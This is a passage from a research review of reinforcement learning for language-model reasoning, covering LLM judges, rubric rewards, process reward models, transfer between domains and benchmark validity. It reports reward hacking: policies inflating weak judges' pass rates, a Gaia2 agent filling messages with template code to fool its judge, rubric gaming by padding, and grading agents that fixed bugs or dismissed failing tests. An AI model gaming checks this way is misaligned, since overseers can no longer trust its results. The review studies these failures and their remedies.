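The damage depends on how often the policy is wrong. If it is right with probability $a$, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth is

$$(1-a)\,\rho^+-a\,\rho^-,$$

where $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are again the false-positive and false-negative rates. The gap can never exceed $1-a$. With reasoning switched on, the policy was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap after training was only 9 points. In a repeat with a Gemma policy, two of five runs showed no inflation. Zhou's headline result therefore describes a policy working near the limit of its ability, but that is also where developers most want training to help.

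Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing did work. It then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, whereas it still accepted 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer. The judge could solve 93% of these problems itself. However, this remedy makes the judge produce a reference answer, so it needs a question with a short answer and a judge that can find it. On programming problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge became less reliable under the same rule, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. A judge could also write its own advice about the contract, but that advice might differ from the letter it is judging even if both were good.

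Zhou's programming experiment also provides a recent comparison with the 2022 curve. A small model wrote 16 programs for each problem and picked the one it judged best. The gap between its acceptance rate and the rate at which the chosen programs passed their tests grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. In the curve's terms, $\alpha$ was close to zero, since the judge's preference carried almost no information about whether a program worked. An 8-billion-parameter judge did better on the same programs, but its gap still reached 38 points.

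*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruder exploit. Gaia2 tests AI agents on tasks in a simulated smartphone, such as finding out which contact the user meets most often. A program checks exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and an LLM judge compares free text with a correct message. During reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated template code. The judge accepted these messages even though they contained no answer and it had a correct message for comparison. Froger and colleagues stopped the exploit by adding a separate check on the style of the message.

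They also labelled 450 runs by hand to compare two ways of using the same judge. When the judge received all the criteria and decided alone, only 53% of the runs it accepted were real successes. When a program checked everything it could check exactly and left only the free text to the judge, the figure was 99%. Dividing the work this way clearly helps, but the runs came from ordinary agents, not from a policy trained against the verifier, so the 99% may not hold after such training.

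### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall opinion with a list of criteria for each prompt. A judge marks each criterion as met ($s_k=1$) or not ($s_k=0$), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

For the advice about the contract, a rubric might give 4 points for the correct deadline for filing a lawsuit and 1 point each for six other items, such as mentioning mediation or estimating legal fees. An answer with the wrong deadline and all six other items scores 0.6, even though a client who follows it may lose the right to sue. An answer with the right deadline and one other item scores only 0.5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a form of reward hacking, since a policy can make up for a critical omission with easy points. It considers, as one alternative, giving credit for a group of criteria only when an answer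 meets all of them.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers against the rubric criteria in some runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B did so in others. A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same answers, but its grades were never used as the reward. At regular checkpoints, the researchers counted how many of the training judge's newly given credits all three panel members rejected.

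With the weaker judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weaker judge made about seven times as many. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or were merely on the right topic.

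On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, a rise and fall like the one Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. This suggests that a better judge delays over-optimisation of the rubric, perhaps beyond the length of a normal training run.

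A higher rubric score doesn't necessarily mean better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical policy trained with the stronger judge against the original model. When the panel's models were given the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content, so a policy can earn most of the points by adding material.

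The panel's preference when judging without a rubric is also only an opinion, and could partly reflect a taste for short answers. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that the number of incorrect claims rose during training, which supports the less favourable verdict. They ran each setting once and didn't test whether a rubric with more penalties would have prevented the decline, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

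Several groups are working on remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the policy doesn't keep optimising the same list. RubricArmor repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. These remedies are hard to test because researchers usually measure gaming as disagreement with a stronger judge, which can also be wrong. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by planting a known bias in the judge, so they can see when the policy begins to exploit it.

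### Scoring the steps of an argument

A process reward model estimates the probability that each step of an argument is correct, which helps show where a long argument went wrong in a way that a single score can't. A common way to score the whole solution is to multiply these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.3, the product falls to 0.25, so one doubtful step can give a low score to a solution that looks good overall.

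In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained a reward model on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps in mathematical solutions. When the model selected from 1,860 solutions to each problem, its selection was correct for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct. This is good evidence that step labels contain useful information, but the problems had known answers, and the scores were used to select solutions, not to train a policy.

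Human labels for steps are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), replaced them with calculated scores. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step is scored by how often the completions reach the right answer. This again requires a reference answer. The score also measures whether a step is useful rather than whether it is valid, so a false step scores high if the model usually notices and repairs it later.

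DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and decided against them. Its researchers had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and telling whether an intermediate step was right, and they found that a learned scorer led to reward hacking. Defining and judging steps is especially hard outside mathematics. In a letter of advice about a lawsuit, the sentence "the other side will probably settle" is hard to mark as correct or incorrect, and its value depends on the rest of the letter.

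DeepSeek later had more success with judging whole proofs. Shao and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier to read a proof, describe its faults, and score it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it fails. A verifier rewarded only for matching mathematicians' scores could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults it describes. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to grade whether the faults are real and justify the score, and included that grade in the verifier's reward.

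The average grade for the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier awarded those grades, so the increase could partly reflect the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier grades highly. The proof writer's results are less open to this objection. Its reward depends on the quality of the proof and on an honest assessment of the proof's faults, so it can raise its reward by finding and fixing faults before it submits. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult competition for university students in North America.

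This arrangement probably works because a claimed fault points to a particular place in a proof. A second reader can check whether a division by zero occurs in line 12 without assessing the whole argument. If the verifier misses an error, however, there is no criticism to check. Shao and colleagues therefore run the verifier many times on the same proof, which catches errors that it finds only some of the time. They also use this procedure to label new, hard-to-grade proofs without human help. Errors that the verifier misses every time still go undetected.

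### Judges that use the finished product

A judge can test some work by using it. For example, opening a website and clicking its buttons reveals faults that are hard to see in the code. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, compares judges that only look at a website with one that uses it.

The team's first judge read the source code, looked at screenshots and marked about 26 criteria per task. Over 671 tasks, it ranked eight models much as people did, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.91 depending on which model judged. But when comparing two websites, it agreed with people only 34–41% of the time, though ties may account for part of the disagreement. A ranking of models averages over hundreds of tasks, so individual mistakes can cancel out, but a reward depends on the score of one output. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the judge is accurate enough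 for training.

Policies trained against judges of this kind learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then built an interactive judge, in which one model reads the task and the page and plans a series of clicks, scrolls and form entries. A browser carries these out and records what happens, and another model scores the recording and the code against the criteria. With this reward, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

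The best evidence for the interactive judge comes from human graders. The team had the judge choose the best of four websites for each task, then trained a model to imitate its choices. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The team didn't report results for a model trained on randomly picked websites, so part of the gain could come from the extra training.

To judge complete software projects, the team used an agent that reads the specification, writes its own tests and runs them. Early versions often read the code without running it. Some repaired the program's bugs before grading it, or gave reasons to disregard tests that had failed. With better instructions, the agent picked the best of up to four projects 67% of the time, up from 58%, but a longer and stricter set lowered the rate to 60%.

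Training on the projects this agent rated highly gave a final benchmark score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number of projects chosen at random. Training on all the available projects, about twice as many, gave 24.8. The agent's judgement therefore helped, but about as much as using more data did.

### Feedback from users and the world

The Qwen Team also learned from people who wanted the work done, using 535,737 exchanges between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant. An LLM judge labelled each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither, and had to quote the words that supported its label. Excluding the opening requests, 3.5% of the replies were approvals, 20.0% were rejections and 76.6% were neither. The engineers mostly moved on to the next request when the assistant did well.

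The judge's task is easier here than in Zhou's experiments, because the engineer has already decided whether the code was acceptable and the judge only has to interpret replies such as "no, revert it". The team trained one model to make approved work more likely and rejected work less likely, and another to imitate all the conversations equally. The first solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified and the second 54.2%. The benchmark uses tests to score solutions, so measuring this gain doesn't rely on the judge that labelled the replies, although the result is still subject to the benchmark's faults.

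Users can only react to what they notice, so an engineer may accept a change whose bug appears three months later. The team collected its feedback before training, but a policy trained repeatedly on new approvals could learn to get them without doing better work. Zhou cites a finding by Wen and colleagues (2025) that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead their human evaluators.

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that rewards should come from the consequences of actions. When an expert grades a proposed action without seeing its result, they write, the policy can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. They would instead use measurements such as exam results, profits or a patient's heart rate. If a user asked for help getting fitter, a learned function might combine heart rate, sleep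 and steps into a reward, and it would be adjusted over time based on the user's satisfaction.

Measuring the result avoids Zhou's problem, because a fitness plan can't lower anyone's resting heart rate just by being persuasive. But the measurement is still a proxy. A phone can count steps when somebody shakes it, and practising on old papers can improve exam results. Somebody also has to decide what matters before choosing a measurement, so part of the original judgement remains.

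Outcomes are also slow and noisy. Suppose clients win 60% of cases after good advice and 50% after poor advice. A good chance of detecting the difference would require nearly 400 comparable cases of each kind, and a lawsuit can take years. Each client either sues or renegotiates, so nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out. A client can also win after poor advice, so a single outcome is even weaker evidence of good reasoning than a match with a reference answer. Silver and Sutton's proposal suits goals with frequent measurements, such as learning a language, much better than rare, high-stakes decisions.

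### Whether a judge can stay ahead of the policy

In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the judge that held up best had 120 billion parameters and was grading a policy with 7 billion. A company training its most capable model has no stronger model to act as judge. Zhang's study of weak test suites cites evidence that more capable models make errors that are harder for verifiers to detect. In a small exploratory test, Zhang asked two frontier models about incorrect programs they had written that had passed weak tests. The models were poor at recognising that these programs were wrong, and even the best judge in the test was much worse at spotting these errors than at spotting a weaker model's errors.

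A judge doesn't have to be more capable than the policy if it has another advantage. It can run the program or open the website, spend longer checking an answer than the policy spent writing it, or answer narrower questions, such as whether a particular fault in a proof is real. In Chen and colleagues' survey, almost every new self-correction system takes its criticism from an external source, such as code execution or retrieved documents.

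The Qwen Team recommends rebuilding the judge as the policy improves. This seems sensible, but a new judge can share the old one's mistakes, and a rising score would then look like progress even if the reasoning had not improved. To check for shared mistakes, developers need cases where they know the right verdict without relying on either judge.

With such cases, they can correct a judge's pass rate for its errors. If the judge accepts a share $p$ of all outputs, $\rho^+$ of the wrong ones and $1-\rho^-$ of the right ones, the true share of right outputs is

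$$a=\frac{p-\rho^+}{1-\rho^--\rho^+}.$$

Before training, Zhou's judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and 96.4% of right ones. Applying those rates to the pass rate after training, 93.8%, gives an estimate of 92% right answers, but only 20% were right. The estimate is wrong because training changed which wrong answers the policy wrote, and the judge accepted far more of the new ones. Cases labelled before training can't reveal this, so developers need to keep labelling new outputs from the current policy. In each round, a few hundred labelled wrong outputs are enough to measure the false-positive rate to within about 5 percentage points.

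Zhang cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2024) that limits how much human labeling a judge can replace. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, it can at best halve the number of true labels an evaluation needs, no matter how statisticians correct the judge's bias.

Mathematicians can easily make labelled cases to test a judge. They can take a proof that Lean has accepted, write it out carefully in prose, and introduce an error for the judge to find. Froger and colleagues tested their Gaia2 verifier similarly, by altering correct sequences of actions so that they knew what the verdict should be. They note that this only catches failures somebody has anticipated, and nobody had anticipated messages full of template code. Planted errors can therefore help reject a bad judge, but they can't replace checks on what the policy writes.

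In medicine and law, the labels have to come from experts, who disagree with one another. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with expert graders about as well as experts on comparable benchmarks agree with each other, so comparing a judge with such graders could hardly show that it was better than the panel. Some parts of an expert's task can still have firm labels. For the contract advice, an expert can look up the filing deadline and read the cases the letter cites. Whether the client should accept a smaller sum now or risk a trial is a matter of opinion, and a judge trained on experts' opinions can at best learn to predict them.

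## Whether training on checkable tasks improves reasoning elsewhere

The transfer hypothesis is that training on tasks with good automatic checks, such as mathematics and code, also improves reasoning on tasks without them, such as legal advice. Practice on mathematics and code could teach a model to split a problem into parts, detect contradictions and recheck its work, and the model might then do the same with a contract. If so, developers might not need an automatic check for legal advice, and the shortcomings of answer keys and judges would matter much less.

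Researchers test whether reasoning gains transfer by training a model on one kind of task and measuring it on another that the training left out. A higher score on the second kind is evidence of transfer, especially if the gain is close to what direct training on that kind would give. An unchanged or lower score is evidence against it. A higher score can mislead, because the model may only have learned to put its answers where the scoring program looks. Researchers can't measure transfer to a task without some way of scoring it, so the evidence comes from exam questions with known answers or from LLM judges, with the weaknesses described in the previous section. Nobody can directly measure transfer to questions such as whether a client should sue.

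### The same training with different prompts and rewards

RLVR and preference training usually differ in both their prompts and their rewards, so comparing them directly can't show which difference caused a gain. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions on many subjects from General-Reasoner, or everyday chatbot requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came either from a verifier with a reference answer or from a reward model without one.

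| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | none | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects | reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

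MATH500 is a set of 500 competition math problems, and the AIME column averages scores on the 2024 to 2026 exams. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an LLM judge prefers the model's reply to one by GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length.

The results partly support the hypothesis. The mathematics prompts contained almost no programming, yet training on them raised the HumanEval score by 24.4 points. But training on chat prompts with a reward model raised the MATH500 score by 7.6 points, though only 4.4% of those prompts were about mathematics or statistics. That was nearly as much as the 8.2 points gained from training on mathematics problems with a verifier. Reasoning gains therefore spread between domains, and most of them didn't require a verifier. The verifier had a small advantage on AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned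 something about correctness from people's preferences, in which case the chat run also got some information about which answers were right.

Training on mathematics with a verifier improved open-ended quality, as measured by AlpacaEval, a bit under half as much as training on chat prompts with a reward model did. A larger number of checkable questions didn't help either, since General-Reasoner's own 4-billion-parameter model trained on 46 times as many prompts and scored only 30.3.

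This comparison favours the reward model, because both it and the AlpacaEval judge approximate human preferences. The chat run therefore trained on something close to what AlpacaEval measures, as the mathematics run did for MATH500. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but ranked the runs in the same order, with 21.9 for the chat run and 8.9 for mathematics with a verifier. This is somewhat reassuring, although different judges can share a preference, as the three in Zhou's experiment did.

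Part of the AlpacaEval gain probably has little to do with reasoning, because the model presumably also learned to finish its replies. On Arena-Hard, another open-ended benchmark, 25.6% of its replies hit the length limit before training, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training with a verifier. Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already answer requests. Mathematics training with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, whereas training on chat prompts with a reward model raised it to 35.1. This suggests that mathematics training does very little to improve the open-ended replies of a model that can already answer requests.

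The MATH500 gain looks more like better reasoning. Yin and colleagues sorted the wrong answers and found that the share with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 19.6% after mathematics training with a verifier, while pure format errors were rare throughout. Coding scores can depend more heavily on layout. When the team repaired misprinted line breaks in programs by the untrained 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the model's score on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, rose from 9.8% to 43.1%. They report the repaired score.

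Training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score to 76.4, achieving about 63% of the full gain. The model is unlikely to have learned much new mathematics from so few prompts, most of which were about other things. It more likely became better at using what it already knew.

### New ability or more reliable ability

Researchers disagree over whether RLVR ever does more than this. The usual evidence is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

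$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first on 30% of attempts and the second on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average over the two problems rises from 16% to 45%.

| | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 42% | 64% | 93% |
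| After training | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt, but the untrained model overtakes it at seven attempts and eventually solves both problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same crossover in real models. They compared open models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model's score was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.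 Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and doesn't teach it new ones. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, raised scores at every number of attempts.

A model can score on pass@k by guessing correctly. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. For 25 of the hardest school word problems, the base model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning on 24, and the trained model on 23. The samples are small, but they make luck an unlikely explanation for the base model's wider coverage.

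Other researchers replied that the training had been too short. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, cite a 2025 report by Liu and colleagues that prolonged training widens the range of problems a model can solve. Their own experiments, with models of 12 and 14 billion parameters, gave mixed results, though the most common pattern was the one Yue and colleagues had found, especially in mathematics. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) also reports this pattern, with pass@64 on MATH500 falling from 95.2% to 92.2% after RLVR. But when Cheng and colleagues trained the Qwen model on mathematics, its pass@1 on BoxNet, a planning task it had rarely solved, rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. They found that coverage mostly grew where the base model had started low.

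Even a higher pass@1024 doesn't prove that a model has learned something new. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.01% to 0.2% per attempt, pass@1024 rises from about 10% to 87%, although the model could already solve the problem on rare attempts. Cheng and colleagues' comparison of solution methods has a similar limitation. Their trained Qwen model used fewer methods per question than the base model (an average of 2.66, down from 3.24), yet 12.7% of its answers used a method that was missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. A method that the base model uses in 2% of its answers has a 72% chance of not appearing in a sample of 16. No finite number of samples can distinguish a new ability from a very rare one, so part of this dispute is about how rare an ability must be before training for it to count as new afterward.

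The pass@k results from Yin and colleagues are consistent with either view. Over the three AIME exams together, the model trained on mathematics with a verifier stayed ahead of the base model up to 32 attempts, where it scored 38.9% and the base model 33.3%. On the 2026 exam alone, which mathematicians wrote after Qwen3's release, the base model scored 36.7% at 32 attempts, the mathematics run 30.0% and the chat run 26.7%. The exam has 30 problems, so the base model's leads there amount to two and three problems. 32 attempts may also be too few to show the crossovers that Yue and colleagues saw.

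Whether RLVR adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable hardly matters to most users. Someone asking for legal advice can't pick the right answer out of a hundred without a way to check them, so a model that is right more often on its first attempt is better for them. The difference matters much more if a system is meant to keep improving through RLVR, because making existing abilities reliable leaves less to gain with each round of training.

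### Gains from random rewards

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, a reward may help even when it carries no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random and other misleading rewards often failed to help other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated the gain from random rewards in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but found that they did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse.

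This is puzzling because a coin toss rewards right and wrong answers equally often, so its effects on the policy should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that removes any further benefit from moving a token's probability beyond a limit in one update, commonly 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, but one with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because a 20% increase would take it past 1. Random rewards can therefore strengthen common habits more freely than rare ones, which raises a model's score if its common habits happen to be good. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasoned by writing computer code without running it, and the share of its answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards.

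Other researchers suspect that Qwen had memorised test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's, and that updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are.

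Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, give the best evidence that memorisation can't be the whole explanation. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and saved copies of OLMo 2 from different points in its original training. In one comparison, two copies trained on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards. The earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs, and the later one gained 13.7. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with meaningless strings of tokens. As long as the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Typical runs gained far less. But nonsense questions with random rewards can't teach arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of the ability.

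A higher score after RLVR is therefore weak evidence that the reward taught the model to reason better. Showing this would require comparing the result with a run on uninformative rewards, repeating it on another family of models, and using problems newer than the model. Yin and colleagues tested a second model family, and their AIME results include an exam newer than the model. But they ran no random-reward control, and their Llama model's MATH500 score rose only from 43.6% to 46.8% after training on mathematics with a verifier. Chat training may have taught Qwen3 reasoning that carried over to mathematics, but it is at least as likely that many kinds of training would have brought out mathematics Qwen3 had already learned.

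### Transfer to law, medicine and planning

Mathematics is a poor test of transfer because a Qwen model's score on it seems to rise after almost any training, so subjects further from mathematics are more informative. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training Qwen3-4B-Base models on any one of four domains raised their mathematics scores. Science scores improved less readily, and scores on logic and puzzles hardly moved unless the model trained on those tasks.

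In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models on 16 benchmarks, including sets of questions on law, finance and medicine, and compared each with the model it had been trained from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains that a model's reinforcement learning had covered and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. One coding model gained 30 points in its training domain and lost 23 elsewhere, while DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model, gained 5.1 points in its training domain and 1.7 elsewhere.

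Those models had different training recipes, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on code, and one on subjects that depend more on knowledge. Training on mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither reliably helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-based subjects did help with mathematics and code, and Yin and colleagues also found strong transfer in that direction.

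Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the reasoning. Mathematics and code follow fixed logical steps, whereas a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence in a long document. Missing knowledge could also explain some of it. If a model has never learned which drugs treat an infection, better reasoning won't let it name the right one, so its medical score might stay flat. But missing knowledge wouldn't explain why some scores fell.

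Cheng and colleagues offer an account of both gains and losses. They treat an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution, and suppose that training on mathematics makes some strategies more likely everywhere. Let $S$ be the strategies that training favours on a new question, and $M$ the ones that work on it. In an idealised case where training runs to its limit, the chance of choosing a strategy that works becomes

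$$P_{\text{after}}(M)=\frac{P_{\text{before}}(S\cap M)}{P_{\text{before}}(S)}.$$

Suppose a model initially sets up equations with probability 0.3, works through cases with probability 0.2, and reads the wording closely with probability 0.5. Suppose also that mathematics training, taken to its limit, eliminates close reading and leaves the other two methods in the same proportion. The chance of setting up equations then rises from 0.3 to 0.6, which helps with a planning task that only equations can solve. But the chance of close reading falls to zero, so the model fails on a contract question that requires it. Real training stops well short of this limit, but it could still improve planning while harming legal reasoning.

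The result also depends on the tendencies the model had before this training. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and on many tests in other fields one model's score rose while the other's fell. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that, among more than 20 open models, some that had improved at mathematics also improved in other domains and others did not. According to *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics preserves other skills better than imitating worked solutions does, although the gains outside mathematics are limited.

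*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer success. After further training on logic puzzles alone, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model improved its best performance on a set of hard mathematics problems from 16% to 36%. This is better evidence than another rise on MATH500 because the problems were difficult and the model wasn't a Qwen model. But 7 of those 20 points came from imitating puzzle solutions, before reinforcement learning began. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) may explain why such transfer is usually partial. In its experiments, general strategies learned from synthetic tasks, such as keeping track of a problem's structure, carried over to mathematics, but models still needed practice in mathematics to apply them well.

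### Better answers or better-placed answers

Some of the apparent transfer to other subjects comes from how answers are scored. RLVR on mathematics usually teaches a model to put its final answer in a box, and many scoring programs look there first. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about a runner's speed. The untrained model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained one put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but a program that reads only boxes marked the untrained model's answer wrong.

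Lyu rescored the outputs of four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models with a program that reads an answer in either place. On multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, the average gain from RLVR was 22.5 points with the usual scoring programs but 4.0 with the new one, so 82% of the original gain came from the format. When language models read the answers instead, that share was 77%. The remaining gain may be real transfer.

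The size of this effect depends on the scoring program and the prompt, so we can't assume that 82% of every published gain is false. Poor prompts can also make a base model look worse than it is. Lyu cites an essay by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the base-model scores in seven reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official results. They found that most of the papers had reported scores that were too low.

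### From small models to frontier models

Lyu also tested a pair of 32-billion-parameter models and found that only about 2% of the gain was due to format, with a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The larger base model already boxed its answers when asked to. This was a single pair with a different training recipe, so size may not explain the difference from the smaller models, but results from small models may not hold for large ones.

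Most of the other experiments used models of between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and many used Qwen models. Frontier models start with much more knowledge, and their developers can train them for far longer on many more kinds of checkable task. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. A model's current score is also a poor guide to how it will respond to training. Mao and colleagues trained two copies of OLMo that both initially solved 3.5% of their arithmetic problems, using the same correct rewards, and the best runs reached 8.5% for one copy and 55% for the other. Whether reasoning transfers in a small model is therefore weak evidence of whether it would in a frontier model.

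There is some evidence that the gap in open-ended quality also exists at a larger scale. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a far bigger model trained with rule-based rewards alone, was also weak at writing, and DeepSeek added reward models when it trained R1. Yin and colleagues, who also used both kinds of reward, got their best mathematics results by training first on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with a reward model. This brought MATH500 to 83.2% and the Arena-Hard score to 80.3, slightly above the 79.4 from chat training alone. A developer with both kinds of reward has little reason to rely on transfer alone, but the quality of the open-ended answers then depends on the reward model, which a policy can learn to exploit.

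## What benchmarks can show about general reasoning

The experiments on transfer all measured reasoning with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone who concludes from a higher score that a model reasons better in general is inferring an ability from a sample of tasks.

### From a sample of tasks to an ability

Suppose somebody had a list of every reasoning task that matters, with a weight $w_t$ for how much each one matters. If a model solves task $t$ with probability $q_t$, its reasoning ability is the weighted average

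$$a=\sum_t w_t\,q_t,\qquad \sum_t w_t=1.$$

A benchmark estimates $a$ by the model's average score on a few hundred tasks. The estimate is right on average under four conditions:

1. The tasks are a random draw from the list, in proportion to their weights.
2. The scoring program marks the answers correctly.
3. The model has not already seen the tasks or their answers.
4. Nobody picked out this model or this result because the score was high.

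A benchmark for a narrow ability can come close to meeting the first condition. For example, anyone can randomly sample addition problems with ten-digit numbers. But nobody has a list of all reasoning tasks, and people would disagree about how much weight to give each one. Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't solve this. Suppose mathematics and law each make up half of what matters, and training raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 90% in mathematics but lowers it from 60% to 50% in law. Its overall accuracy stays at 70%, but a benchmark that contains only mathematics would show a gain of about 10 points, even with 100,000 problems.

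### Construct validity

Psychologists can't observe intelligence or extraversion directly, so they infer them from answers to test questions. Construct validity is the degree to which a test's scores support claims about what the test is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Measuring what Matters*. Their 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, and 18.5% of the benchmarks were about reasoning.

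About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, and only 16% used statistical tests or gave margins of error when comparing models. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its name suggested.

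Many benchmarks took their tasks from convenient sources, which can bias them in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will do on the same kinds of problem with awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school word problems, but ask for a clearer argument when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

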